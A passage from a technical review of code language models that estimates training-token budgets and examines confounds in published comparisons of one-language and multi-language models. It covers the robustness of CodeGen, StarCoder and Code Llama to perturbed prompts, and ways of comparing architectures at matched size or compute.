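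|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 75 | 12 | 87 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2.7B | 150 | 24 | 174 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 6.1B and 16.1B | 300 | 49 | 349 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

At every size, Mono processed about seven times as much Python as Multi.

The sum assumes, among other things, that batch sizes are in tokens. Nijkamp and colleagues give no unit, but if batch sizes were in sequences of 2,048 tokens, a single code stage of the 2.7B model would have used about 300 trillion tokens, which isn't credible.

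The estimate also assumes proportional sampling, but this makes fairly little difference. Drawing equally on all six languages would give 25 billion tokens of Python instead of 24 billion. The order of the data could matter more, because Nijkamp and colleagues shuffled each year's files separately. But if the 2.7B model made one full pass and then began another, it must have processed between 19 and 39 billion tokens of Python, which would put Mono's total between 169 and 189 billion.

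The sum is also right only if Salesforce released the models from the final step, and it leaves out any Python in the Pile. The 2.7B CodeGen-NL processed roughly 29 billion tokens of code from the Pile, but that figure isn't broken down by language. Both later variants build on that training, so the omission doesn't affect the difference between them.

CodeGen-Mono therefore had far more Python training than CodeGen-Multi and twice as much code training overall (30% more training in total, counting the Pile). At the 2.7B model size, the training they share includes about 126 billion tokens in the other five languages, so comparing them can't show the effect of training on Python alone.

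Mono and Multi also differ in smaller ways. The learning rate rose again at the start of the Mono stage and then decayed a second time, and the model trained on Python last. In the Multi stage, each text began with a label naming its programming language, so a benchmark prompt without that label may suit Mono slightly better.

Contamination may favour Mono too. Salesforce collected its Python dataset in October 2021, a few months after HumanEval and MBPP came out. None of the five processing steps that Nijkamp and colleagues list involves removing benchmark problems, so the published description leaves open whether the problems were in the data.

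The token counts also complicate ReCode's comparison of model sizes. Wang and colleagues saw signs that larger models might be overfitting, but the 6.1B and 16.1B versions of CodeGen-Mono were trained on twice as many tokens as the 2.7B version and went over the same Python four times instead of twice. That repetition could encourage overfitting at any model size. Comparing 6.1B with 16.1B avoids this problem because both were trained on the same number of tokens.

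ReCode's comparison of CodeGen with GPT-J has a similar weakness. GPT-J was also trained on the Pile, so its closest relative in the CodeGen family is CodeGen-NL. The two have similar HumanEval scores at about 6 billion parameters, 11.6% for GPT-J and 10.4% for CodeGen-NL. The CodeGen model that ReCode compares with GPT-J was trained on a further 600 billion tokens of code. This extra training is probably the main reason it solves more problems than GPT-J, and may explain some of the difference in robustness.

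### What Liu and colleagues' results support

Liu and colleagues made the main published case for one-language models in June 2025. They started with the 157,121 text-generation models on Hugging Face and narrowed these to six: CodeGen-2B-mono, CodeGen-2B-multi, InCoder-1B, GPT-J-6B, CodeLlama-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CodeGen is the only family in the study with both a mono and a multi version, and only at one size.

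Liu and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval and MBPP, with 28 kinds of edit from ReCode and six from OpenAttack, a toolkit for attacking models that process natural language. This produced 38,692 perturbed prompts. Some edits changed the code in the prompt, some changed the task description, and others added comments or turned descriptions into comments. They conclude that, for edits to the task description, mono models "consistently demonstrate superior robustness to every perturbation", and suggest that future developers consider specialising.

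Their tables do show a higher Robust Pass for CodeGen-mono under every edit, but, as with ReCode, much of that lead comes from its higher nominal score. Of the 17 edits to HumanEval task descriptions, mono has the smaller Robust Drop on nine, multi on seven, and they tie on one. Multi does better on all four of ReCode's character-level edits, with a median drop of 2% against mono's 11%. Turning HumanEval docstrings into comments lowers mono's score by 16% and raises multi's by 4%.

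Some of the rows that most strongly favour CodeGen-mono also look wrong. On MBPP, CodeGen-multi loses more than half of its score under three OpenAttack methods (TextBugger, PSO and FD). For CodeGen-mono, Robust Drop and Robust Relative are both exactly zero under those methods, which means that none of the 974 outcomes changed. But simple typos reduce its MBPP score by a third. It seems likely that either CodeGen-mono received the original prompts by mistake in those three tests or someone entered the wrong results.

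These rows produce the study's largest gap. For word-level edits to MBPP descriptions, the median drop is 0.3% for mono and 48% for multi. With only the three word-level edits from ReCode, the gap is much smaller, with medians of 25% for mono and 42% for multi.

The HumanEval results also have problems. The row for another attack, HotFlip, is identical to a row for renamed variables for all three models in the table. TextBugger's drops of 43% for mono and 59% for multi appear to use the wrong baseline. They correspond to falls from 67 solved problems to 38 and from 49 to 20. However, the models solve 67 and 49 problems when the prompt includes half the solution, and only 41 and 23 on ordinary prompts. If the attacked prompts were also ordinary, as the scores suggest, the drops are only 7% and 13%.

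CodeGen-2B-mono probably does hold up somewhat better than CodeGen-2B-multi under many edits to Python prompts, though by less than in the published tables. According to the training record, the two models have the same architecture, and because one started from the other's weights, they also share a tokenizer. The difference therefore can't come from mono's "optimized architectures" or multi's "generalized tokenization", which Liu and colleagues give as partial explanations alongside mono's specialised focus.

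Nijkamp and colleagues give figures for CodeGen's training, although Liu and colleagues describe the training of the models they tested as opaque. Adding a large amount of Python training to CodeGen-Multi produced a model that solves more Python problems under perturbation. That is the only safe conclusion, because the figures leave at least three possible explanations for the improvement: seven times as much Python, twice as much code training, and finishing on Python. It doesn't follow that someone with a fixed budget should train on one language.

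One could test the effect of training length by giving CodeGen-Multi another 150 billion tokens of the same six languages. Python is about 16% of that mix, so to match Mono's exposure to Python, Multi would need nearly 1.1 trillion tokens of code in total, over three times as much code as Mono was trained on.

### Llama 3 and CodeLlama

Liu and colleagues also report that Llama 3, a general-purpose model, is more robust than Code Llama, a specialised code model, in some of their tests. They present this as a surprising result about general and specialised models, but these two models aren't suitable for that comparison. Code Llama was built from Llama 2, not Llama 3, and the study compared an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 with a version of Code Llama that had not been instruction-tuned.

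Llama 2 7B would be a better general-purpose model to compare with Code Llama 7B, because Code Llama was trained starting from Llama 2. Rozière and colleagues report HumanEval scores of 12.2% for Llama 2 and 33.5% for Code Llama at that size. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, 80 billion of them code, and Code Llama was trained on another 500 billion, 85% of them code. Testing both models on perturbed prompts would show how that extra training affected robustness.

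CodeLlama also seems to have malfunctioned in Liu and colleagues' tests. It solved nine of the 164 HumanEval problems, or 5.5%, while its published score is 33.5%, or 55 problems. The CodeGen models scored 25.0% and 14.0%, close to the 23.7% and 14.5% that Nijkamp and colleagues report.

Comparing nominal scores with the developer's own figures is a quick test of the whole set-up. A gap of a point or two is normal, since sampling settings vary. When a model scores a sixth of its published figure, its robustness scores are weak evidence about the model until someone finds the cause.

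### The lineage of other Python variants

Other developers have also made Python variants by continuing to train a multi-language model. The amount of additional training varies greatly, and so does the usefulness of each pair of original model and Python variant for studying robustness.

*StarCoder* (2023) describes two 15.5-billion-parameter models from the BigCode project. StarCoderBase processed 1 trillion tokens from more than 80 programming languages and related text such as GitHub discussions. Python files made up 7.9% of the data, and the developers sampled most sources in proportion to their volume, so the model processed about 79 billion tokens of Python, plus perhaps 17 billion from notebooks. StarCoder is StarCoderBase trained on a further 35 billion tokens of Python, about two passes over the Python data, with a peak learning rate one-sixth of the original.

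The BigCode developers also removed training files that contained docstrings or solutions from HumanEval or MBPP. Python had the most matches of any language, with 558 files. Reworded copies may remain, but contamination is less of a concern for both StarCoder models than for CodeGen.

Code Llama's Python exposure has to be calculated from its training stages. In the Python variant's last main stage, Rozière and colleagues used 100 billion tokens. About 75 billion of these were Python, which amounted to 3.69 passes over their Python dataset, so one pass is about 20 billion tokens. The earlier stage made 2.03 passes over a larger code dataset that included all of this Python, which adds about 41 billion Python tokens. The last stage also included some general code, which contained perhaps another billion tokens of Python.

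| Python variant | Python tokens before the last stage | Python tokens added | Total compared with before | Extra code-stage training | HumanEval pass@1, multi-language version | HumanEval pass@1, Python variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono 2.7B | 24 billion | 150 billion | 7.2 times | 100% | 14.5% | 23.7% |
| Code Llama - Python 7B | 41 billion | 76 billion | 2.8 times | 20% | 33.5% | 38.4% |
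| StarCoder 15.5B | 79 billion | 35 billion | 1.4 times | 3.5% | 30.4% | 33.6% |

The pair with the largest relative increase in Python training data also has the largest gain in nominal score. Three pairs are too few to prove a pattern, especially as the models differ in size and starting ability, but the result is consistent with training on Python driving the improvement.

StarCoder and StarCoderBase are a better pair for studying robustness than the two CodeGen models. Their training lengths differ so little that this could hardly explain a large difference in robustness. However, 35 billion tokens may change robustness only slightly, and a small change is hard to detect with 164 problems. The difference in robustness between the CodeGen models is large, but it has too many possible causes.

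At 7B and 13B, the released multi-language Code Llama models were trained to fill gaps in code as well as to predict the next token, while the Python variants were trained without gap-filling. The Python variants therefore started from an earlier model that also lacked this training, not from the released Code Llama. Rozière and colleagues found that gap-filling training lowered scores on HumanEval and MBPP by only 0.6 percentage points on average at 7B and 1.1 points at 13B, but its effect on robustness may not be as small. At 34B neither model has this training, so this difference doesn't affect that pair.

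The two 7B models probably also differ in how long they trained on long files. The multi-language model trained on them for 3,000 steps, while the default was 10,000. This difference would appear in a record of each model's training but not in the model names.

"Mono-language" refers to the last part of these models' training, which was on Python. That training doesn't make them forget other languages. StarCoder scores 31.6% on C++, slightly higher than StarCoderBase at 30.6%. Over six languages other than Python, Code Llama - Python 7B averages 27.5% and the multi-language version 26.3%. At 34B, the multi-language version is ahead, with 36.4% against 35.1%.

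CodeGen2.5, a later Salesforce family, was trained in the same order, but its training record is less complete. *CodeGen2.5-7B-multi*, by Nijkamp, Hayashi and colleagues, reports that the multi-language version processed 1.4 trillion tokens of StarCoderData, BigCode's dataset. Salesforce puts one pass at about 300 billion tokens, so the model made nearly five passes, with the data in the same order each time. If Python had the same share as in StarCoderBase's training, the model processed about 110 billion Python tokens.

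The mono version continues from there, but the card for Salesforce's *CodeGen2.5-7B-mono* describes it as "Further trained on additional Python tokens" without giving the amount. Mono must have had more Python and more training, but the size of these two confounds is unknown, so this pair can't add much to what the CodeGen and StarCoder pairs could show.

An "instruct" model can be a Python variant too. CodeGen2.5-instruct continues from the mono version. The 70B version of Code Llama - Instruct continues from Code Llama - Python, while the smaller versions continue from the multi-language models. Comparing the 70B instruct model with a smaller one therefore also means comparing models trained on different amounts of Python.

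Studies that weren't designed to compare training languages often mix these lineages. *NLPerturbator* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested six code models on task descriptions with realistic slips, such as repeated words and typos, and found average falls of 4.8% to 6.1% in pass@1. The six were StarCoder, CodeGen2.5-7B-mono, a Python version of WizardCoder, and the multi-language versions of InCoder, CodeGeeX2 and Code Llama. This selection is sensible for measuring the effect of such slips, but it doesn't include any Python variant together with the model it came from, so splitting the six into mono and multi groups would mostly compare model families.

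All the Python variants in the table come from families that appeared in 2022 or 2023. It is unclear how often developers still released one-language variants in 2025 and 2026. Liu and colleagues used a 2022 pair for their 2025 comparison. If a newer family has no such pair, researchers who want to vary the mix of languages will have to train the models themselves.

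## Comparing one-language and multi-language training with matched budgets

Researchers who train their own models can remove many of the confounds in comparisons of released models, but not all of them at once. Suppose one model trains only on Python and another of the same size trains on Python and Java. Ideally the two would match on Python exposure, total training tokens and unique data (the amount of text before counting repeats). They can't match on both Python exposure and total tokens, because some of the two-language model's tokens are Java, so it needs a longer run to process as much Python.

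### Three designs and three questions

Researchers must either repeat the Python-only model's data or find more Python to lengthen its training. This choice determines whether both models train on the same amount of unique data. The table shows the options when the two-language model trains on 64 billion tokens each of Python and Java.

| Design | Data for the Python-only model | What matches | What differs | Question it answers |
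|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 64 billion tokens of Python, once | Python exposure, unique Python | The two-language model trains for twice as long | Does adding Java help, if the extra training is affordable? |
| Equal total, repeated data | The same 64 billion tokens, twice | Total tokens, unique Python | The Python-only model has twice the Python exposure but half the unique data | When the Python runs out, is it better to repeat it or to add Java? |
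| Equal total, fresh data | 128 billion different tokens of Python | Total tokens, total unique data | The Python-only model has twice the Python exposure and twice the unique Python | With plenty of Python and a fixed budget, is it better to specialise? |

The two-language model is the same in every row, so a laboratory could make all three comparisons with four models. A copy of a 128-billion-token model saved halfway through its training wouldn't be a fair substitute for one of the four, because it would usually be worse than a model that had finished a shorter run. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and a model tends to improve as they do so.

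The last question matters most to a developer with a fixed budget, but neither of the two main studies addresses it. One used equal exposure, and the other used equal totals with repeated data.

### Models with equal exposure to each language

Athiwaratkun and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs ran the study that measured robustness. They collected 101 GB of Python, 177 GB of Java and 216 GB of JavaScript from openly licensed code on GitHub. They removed duplicates, files that wouldn't parse, and the original HumanEval and MBPP problems. Then they trained four models at each of four sizes, one on each language and one on all three.

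Each one-language model processed 210 billion tokens. The multi-language model processed 210 billion tokens of each language, or 630 billion in total. At 13 billion parameters, for example, a one-language model trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. The multi-language model trained for 300,000 steps with the same batch size.

MBXP, a version of MBPP in more than ten programming languages, was built to test the models in several languages. A rule-based converter translates each problem's prompt and tests, but it doesn't need to translate the solution because grading requires only the tests. The table gives pass@1 in percent with greedy decoding, and "one" means the model trained only on the language of the test.

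| Size | Python: one | multi | Java: one | multi | JavaScript: one | multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 8.1 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 672M | 19.8 | 19.7 | 11.4 | 17.3 | 14.4 | 21.4 |
| 2.7B | 24.1 | 27.0 | 15.3 | 22.5 | 19.7 | 27.2 |
| 13B | 33.6 | 35.3 | 19.8 | 30.3 | 23.6 | 36.1 |

At the smallest size, the one-language models win on Python and JavaScript, perhaps because such a small model has little capacity for three languages. From 2.7 billion parameters up, the multi-language model wins on all three languages, but by very different margins. At 13 billion, it solves about 50% more of the Java and JavaScript problems but only 5% more of the Python ones, a difference of 17 problems out of 974.

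The advantage doesn't carry over to every kind of problem. On MathQA, a set of math word problems, each 13-billion-parameter model had 100 tries per problem. The Python-only model solved 20.2% in Python and the multi-language model solved 13.4%. In Java the multi-language model was ahead, 18.1% to 14.9%, and in JavaScript they were level. Adding four worked examples to the prompt nearly closed the gap in Python, to 22.8% against 21.5%, so much of that gap may have come from the unfamiliar prompt format.

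### The robustness result

Athiwaratkun and colleagues perturbed the docstrings in MBXP by translating them into another language and back, changing the case of some letters, or swapping words for synonyms. Because they averaged pass@1 over the three edits instead of taking the worst case, their drops can't be compared with ReCode's Robust Drops. They also tested Ruby, PHP and Kotlin, which weren't training languages for any of the models.

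| Test languages | Models | Original prompts | Perturbed prompts | Points lost | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, Java, JavaScript | Multi-language | 21.36% | 19.73% | 1.63 | 7.63% |
| Python, Java, JavaScript | One-language | 16.90% | 15.24% | 1.66 | 9.81% |
| Ruby, PHP, Kotlin | Multi-language | 6.78% | 6.24% | 0.54 | 7.98% |
| Ruby, PHP, Kotlin | One-language | 2.72% | 2.47% | 0.25 | 8.97% |

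Their headline figures are average drops of 7.80% for multi-language models and 9.39% for one-language models. Each is the plain mean of two drops, so the three unfamiliar languages get as much weight as the three familiar ones.

One-language and multi-language models lose almost exactly the same number of points on the languages they trained on. The multi-language models have a smaller percentage drop because they start from a higher score. This is still a small advantage, since they solve more problems and don't lose more of them. If the one-language models had also dropped by 7.63%, they would have scored 15.6% on the perturbed prompts instead of 15.2%.

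The results by size suggest that greater capability alone does not reduce the percentage drop. Averaged over both kinds of model, the score on original prompts rises from 2.3% at 125 million parameters to 12.6% at 13 billion, while the drop stays between 8.0% and 9.4%. This supports the researchers' conclusion that training on several languages helps. But the drop also varies between sizes by as much as 1.4 points, with no trend, and the headline difference between the two kinds of model is only 1.6 points. The researchers report no repeat training runs, so chance could account for much of that difference.

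The averages also give little information about Python, the only language Liu and colleagues tested. The averages seem to combine all four model sizes, because averaging the nominal scores over sizes and languages gives nearly the same starting figures, 21.3% and 16.8%. Most of the gap between these figures comes from Java and JavaScript. On Python alone, the averages are 22.1% and 21.4%. The appendix shows the perturbed results for each language only in a chart and gives no separate drops for Python.

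Some of the edits may also have changed the task. In one failure the researchers show, a function has to "check if all values are same in a dictionary". The synonym edit changed "same" to "like", which made the sentence unclear enough that many programmers would have asked what it meant. The 672-million-parameter Python model wrote code that checks whether every value is an integer.

### Three times the training

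The biggest weakness of the equal-exposure design is that the multi-language model trained for three times as long as each one-language model. Athiwaratkun and colleagues accurately describe the design as using "the same compute budget for each language". One multi-language model takes as much compute to train as the three one-language models combined, so the comparison is fair for a company that has to support all three languages. But it doesn't show that Java and JavaScript made the model more robust, because extra training in any language might have done the same.

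The CodeGen pair has the same problem in reverse. CodeGen-Mono had twice as much code training as CodeGen-Multi, and it held up better on most of ReCode's tests. In both studies, the model that trained longer tended to be more robust. Neither study can rule out that training length alone explains both results and their apparent disagreement.

The choice of edits may explain part of the disagreement too. ReCode's MBPP results for individual docstring edits, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reproduces, include both back-translation, which was one of the three edits in MBXP, and typos, which were not. These are the Robust Drops in percent:

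| CodeGen size | Back-translation: mono | multi | Typos: mono | multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 4.2 | 2.7 | 33.7 | 51.6 |
| 6B | 0.3 | −0.5 | 33.5 | 54.9 |
| 16B | 4.8 | 4.7 | 31.1 | 47.7 |

CodeGen-Multi has a smaller drop than CodeGen-Mono under back-translation at every size, though only slightly at 16B. CodeGen-Mono has a much smaller drop under typos. Which model has the smaller drop therefore depends on the edit, and on the edit that both studies used, the comparison weakly agrees with the MBXP result.

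### Repeated data

Training the Python-only model on 630 billion tokens would require many passes over the available Python data. Athiwaratkun and colleagues give the size of their data in gigabytes, so the number of passes has to be estimated. At CodeGen's 3.3 bytes per token, 101 GB of Python is about 31 billion tokens, so training on 210 billion tokens takes about seven passes. At Code Llama's 3.9 bytes per token, it takes about eight. Java would have needed four or five passes and JavaScript three or four.

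The Python-only model and the multi-language model trained on the Python data the same number of times, so repetition doesn't explain the difference between them. But the obvious control experiment, training a Python-only model on 630 billion tokens, would repeat the same files 20 to 25 times, and by then the model might be memorising them more than learning from them. If it did badly, nobody could tell whether the cause was the repetition or the lack of other languages.

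*CodeAlchemy* (2026) suggests that training on varied data works better than repeating the same data. A model trained on one pass over a mixture of several kinds of code data scored 46.3% on HumanEval, compared with 31.1% for five passes over raw code and 35.4% for five passes over a single kind of rewritten code. The mixture differed from the raw code in quality as well as variety, so repetition doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a one-language model trained on many passes over its data may score poorly for reasons that have little to do with the number of languages.

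A control that takes less compute is to shorten the multi-language model's training. With 70 billion tokens of each language, it would train on as many tokens in total as a one-language model, using a third of the compute of the multi-language model that the Amazon researchers trained. It would process only a third as much Python as the Python-only model, in two or three passes over the data. If it were still more robust, extra training couldn't be the reason. The researchers report no such model.

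### Code from one language inside another's files

Athiwaratkun and colleagues attribute the advantage of multi-language models to data "spillover": files in one language often contain code in another. For instance, a Python script in the Brython project stores a JavaScript program as a string and writes it out, and similar cases are common in Python web projects. The researchers sorted files by extension and checked that they parsed, but this doesn't remove JavaScript inside a Python string or comment, so a "Python-only" model also trains on some JavaScript.

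The 13-billion-parameter Python model solved 13.8% of the JavaScript problems and 5.7% of the Java problems. The Java and JavaScript models solved almost no Python problems, presumably because few Java or JavaScript files contain Python. This would explain why multi-language training helps some languages much more than others. The multi-language model can learn JavaScript from all three sets of files but Python only from the Python files, so it trains on little more Python than the Python-only model does.

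The explanation fits the results well, but the researchers didn't measure how much embedded code there was or retrain a model without it. They also suggest a second explanation: the same tasks turn up in different languages, so a model that learns to solve a task in one can reuse the method in another. To separate the two, they propose testing models on a newly invented language, which couldn't have appeared in any training file. They admit that a new language would probably share loops, conditions and lists with existing ones, so success wouldn't prove much. Filtering out the embedded code and retraining would be a more direct test.

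Athiwaratkun and colleagues also tested CodeGen on MBXP, and the results are more evidence that skills transfer between languages. The table shows CodeGen's pass@1 in percent before and after extra training on Python.

| CodeGen size | Java: Multi | Mono | JavaScript: Multi | Mono | PHP: Multi | Mono |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 8.2 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2B | 19.6 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 22.0 | 2.9 | 9.2 |
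| 6B | 21.7 | 19.8 | 22.9 | 27.7 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| 16B | 28.1 | 26.8 | 26.3 | 32.8 | 10.4 | 18.9 |

Training on Python alone made models with 2B or more parameters better at JavaScript and PHP and slightly worse at Java. The smallest model lost most of its ability in Java. Spillover could explain the pattern, since PHP and JavaScript are both web languages and Python files often contain web code. A general improvement in solving this kind of problem could also explain it.

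CodeGen's results also show that the one-language models weren't short of exposure to their own languages. By the same calculation as for Python, the 16B version of CodeGen-Multi processed about 89 billion tokens of Java and 24 billion of JavaScript, and it solves 28.1% of the problems in Java and 26.3% in JavaScript. The 13B Java and JavaScript models each processed 210 billion tokens of their own language but solve only 19.8% and 23.6%. The comparison is rough because CodeGen-Multi belongs to a different model family, is slightly larger and was also trained on a great deal of English. But it suggests that improving the Java model would have required something other than more Java data.

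Transfer can occur even when the new training data contain none of the target language. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model to fill gaps in code without making things up. The researchers kept the number of training examples at 16,000, none of them in Python. As they spread these examples over more languages, exact matches on the Python part of the test rose from 1.9% to 28.9%. They think that telling the right name from a plausible wrong one is much the same task in every language. Using more than five languages brought no further overall benefit.

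### Repeating a language or adding another

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of language mixtures, *Scaling Laws for Code*, with more than 1,000 training experiments on seven languages. They measured validation loss, which is the model's average error when it predicts the next token in code kept out of its training, so lower is better.

Their first 420 models each trained on a single language. There were ten sizes, from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, and six training lengths, from 2 to 64 billion tokens. For each language they fitted a curve of the form

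L(N, D) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (D_c / D)^α_D + L_∞

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. N_c and D_c are constants. The exponents α_N and α_D control how quickly the loss falls as the model or its training data grows, and L_∞ is the loss that would remain however large both became. Python had the highest exponents, so it gains the most from more data, and also the highest remaining loss, so it is the hardest of the seven to predict.

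The next experiment matched total training tokens by repeating data. Each model trained on 128 billion tokens, either 64 billion tokens of one language seen twice or 64 billion tokens of that language and 64 billion of another. The table shows how much the second language improved the loss on the first, compared with repeating the first.

| Target language | Loss after two passes over it | Most helpful second language | Least helpful second language |
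|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.753 | Java, 1.4% better | Rust, 2.7% worse |
| Java | 0.903 | C#, 20.6% better | Python, 6.0% better |
| JavaScript | 0.542 | Python, 5.5% better | Go, 1.3% better |
| TypeScript | 0.535 | Python, 4.2% better | Rust, 1.2% better |
| C# | 0.346 | Python, 3.8% better | Go, 1.9% better |
| Go | 0.433 | Python, 4.8% better | JavaScript, 2.7% better |
| Rust | 0.395 | JavaScript, 4.2% better | Go, 2.8% better |

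For six of the seven languages, adding any second language was better than a second pass over the first. The exception was Python, which five of its six partners made worse, by 1% to 2.7%, and only Java helped. This agrees with the results on MBXP, where Python gained the least from multi-language training. It also fits Python's high exponents, if a second pass over the data is worth nearly as much as new data.

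Yang and colleagues say that a positive gain is an improvement, but they define the gain as the loss with a second language minus the loss with repetition. Since lower loss is better, that formula would make improvements negative. The columns in their table of losses are also in a different order from the headings. The losses match the percentages and the text when read in the order Python, TypeScript, Rust, Java, Go, JavaScript, C#. The models are described as having a fixed architecture but also as ranging from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, so it is unclear which size the table is for.

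The results for Java look suspicious. According to the fitted curves, Java should be about as easy to predict as Rust, and the other six losses in the table follow the predicted order exactly. Yet Java's loss after two passes is the highest of all, more than twice Rust's. The Java training or test data was probably unusual in some way, so Java's 20.6% gain from adding C# may not recur elsewhere. The other five languages that benefit gain between 1.2% and 5.5%.

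Yang and colleagues conclude that languages with similar syntax help each other the most, but the pattern is weak apart from Java and C#. Python was the most helpful partner for four languages, including JavaScript, which gained more from Python than from its close relative TypeScript. One possible reason is that the Python data contained versions of the same programs as the other languages' data. The researchers describe the Python data in their first experiment this way, and if they used the same data for the mixtures, a model trained on Python and Go could have seen many programs in both languages.

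None of these results measure robustness, and validation loss is an uncertain guide even to ordinary scores. Athiwaratkun and colleagues found that their one-language models had lower validation loss in every language, although their multi-language models solved more problems at the larger sizes. The two studies' loss results also conflict. Athiwaratkun and colleagues' multi-language models had higher loss despite processing just as much of each language, plus a lot of data from the others. In the mixture experiment, adding a second language usually lowered the loss, even though it halved the exposure to the first. The studies differ in model size, data, number of languages and number of passes, any of which might explain the conflict.

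Two models can also score differently after training on the same mixture of languages. In a later experiment, Yang and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same trillion tokens, which included Python programs and their translations. For one model they shuffled the files, and for the other they placed each program next to its translation. At 7 billion parameters, placing programs next to their translations lowered the Python score from 34.2% to 26.2% and raised the Java score from 14.6% to 32.3%. The average over five languages rose only slightly, from 32.5% to 33.8%. In a robustness test that used only Python, these two models would therefore start with nominal scores 8 percentage points apart, despite having the same training data.

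### What else can change the result

Some smaller studies measure other tasks but show more clearly how the design affects the answer.

Schall, Czinczoll and de Melo (2024), in *CommitBench*, studied commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. They trained four models to write these messages, both on each of six programming languages separately and on all six together. Joint training did better in 22 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other two. The researchers had expected separate training to do better, at least for languages with plenty of data.

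The joint and single-language models all made 40 passes over their training data, so this is another equal-exposure design. Judging by the number of examples, the joint models made about 12 times as many training updates as the Go model and 3.5 times as many as the Python model. Schall and colleagues think these extra updates are the likelier reason for the gains, because Python had the most examples and gained the least. The average gain was 0.005 for Python and 0.023 for Go, on a 0-to-1 scale measuring overlap with the programmer's own message.

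Extra updates could explain that pattern, but so could transfer between languages, since a language with little data of its own has more to gain from the others. Training the Go model for 12 times as many steps would help distinguish the two explanations, though it would mean 480 passes over the same examples. Each experiment was run only once.

Whether one-language or multi-language training works better also depends on the task. *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (Chen, Fard and colleagues, 2022) compared models on Ruby. At summarising code, the two multi-language models did best, scoring 3.1 and 3.9 out of 100 for overlap with reference summaries, against 2.4 to 2.8 for the six models pre-trained on one language. At finding the right function from a description, all six one-language models did better than the multi-language models,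 by up to 35%, and the one pre-trained on Ruby did best.

Chen, Fard and colleagues trained the one-language models themselves, starting from a simpler design, but the multi-language models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, were built by other researchers. The two groups therefore differ in training method as well as languages. The one-language models also went through a second stage of training on all six languages before these tests, so the comparison is about the first stage of training.

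Even the result for summaries depends on the scoring method. GraphCodeBERT's summaries had the best overlap score, but paid raters gave them the lowest ratings for informativeness, relevance and usefulness in understanding the code. The rating differences were small, at most 0.24 on a five-point scale.

Leaving out Ruby also lowered scores far more in the search task than in the summary task. For summaries, a model trained on Java and then Python, but never on Ruby, scored 2.8, as good as any of the one-language models that had Ruby in their second stage. For search, the best score was 0.37 without Ruby and 0.57 with it, on a scale where 1 means that the right function always comes first.

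Another confound is the variety of problems in the training data. JavaScript programs tend to be about web pages and Java programs about business systems, so adding languages also adds new kinds of task. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) compared two training sets of 5,000 coding problems each, one varied and the other full of similar problems. Training on the varied set gave a HumanEval score of 56.7%, compared with 50.0% for the other set. The number of languages did not cause this difference of 11 problems.

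None of these other studies tests robustness, and the 2022 experiment on MBXP still seems to be the only controlled comparison that does. Parallel data would allow a better comparison. If every program exists in both Python and Java, researchers can vary the number of languages and the number of problems separately.

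## Comparing architectures at equal size, data or compute

Wang and colleagues matched CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J only by size, at about 6 billion parameters each. Matching by size is sensible for someone whose hardware can't hold a larger model, but it is a poor way to find out whether one architecture is more robust than another. In their footnote on "subtle architecture-wise differences", Wang and colleagues write, "We leave further ablation study for future work." An ablation study changes one part of a design at a time.

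### What equal size leaves unmatched

The easiest difference to estimate is training compute, the number of additions and multiplications that training takes. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the sum of two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

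Models of similar size can train on very different amounts of data. *InCoder* (Fried, Aghajanyan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 6.7 billion parameters that trained on 52 billion tokens. CodeGen-6B-mono has 6.1 billion parameters, but the step counts and batch sizes that Nijkamp and colleagues give imply that it trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, with 700 billion from the Pile and 300 billion in each of the two code stages.

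InCoder-6B: 6 × 6.7 billion × 52 billion ≈ 2.1 × 10²¹ operations

CodeGen-6B-mono: 6 × 6.1 billion × 1.3 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²² operations

CodeGen is slightly smaller than InCoder but took about 23 times as much computation to train, according to a rough formula. Fried and colleagues put InCoder's compute at 3.0 × 10²¹, over 40% higher than the formula's estimate, perhaps because they counted work that the formula leaves out, such as comparing each token with earlier ones. Using their figure, CodeGen still took 16 times as much computation.

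A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. For example, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) mentions Marin 535B-A23B, which has 535 billion parameters, about 23 billion of which are active for any one token. Training it takes roughly as much compute per token as training an ordinary 23-billion-parameter model, but storing it takes far more memory. Anyone who compares such a model with another "at equal size" has to say whether size means total or active parameters, and has to use the active count in the compute formula.

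Encoder-decoder models need a similar adjustment. In these models, an encoder processes the prompt and a decoder generates the answer. If the two parts are equally large, each token passes through only half of the parameters, so a 6-billion-parameter encoder-decoder uses about as much compute per token as a 3-billion-parameter decoder-only model.

Equal token counts don't guarantee equal amounts of text either. According to *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026), Llama 3.2's tokenizer averages 4.5 characters per token on a sample of code and Gemma 2's averages 3.7, so Gemma 2 would need about 22% more tokens for the same code. On English, Gemma 2's tokenizer uses slightly fewer tokens than Llama 3.2's.

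This also affects how much code fits in a model's context, which is limited to a set number of tokens. InCoder and CodeGen both have a limit of 2,048 tokens, but InCoder can fit more code because its tokens are longer, at about 3.9 bytes each over its training data, compared with 3.3 for CodeGen on Python. The difference hardly matters for HumanEval's short prompts, but it could matter for tasks that involve whole files.

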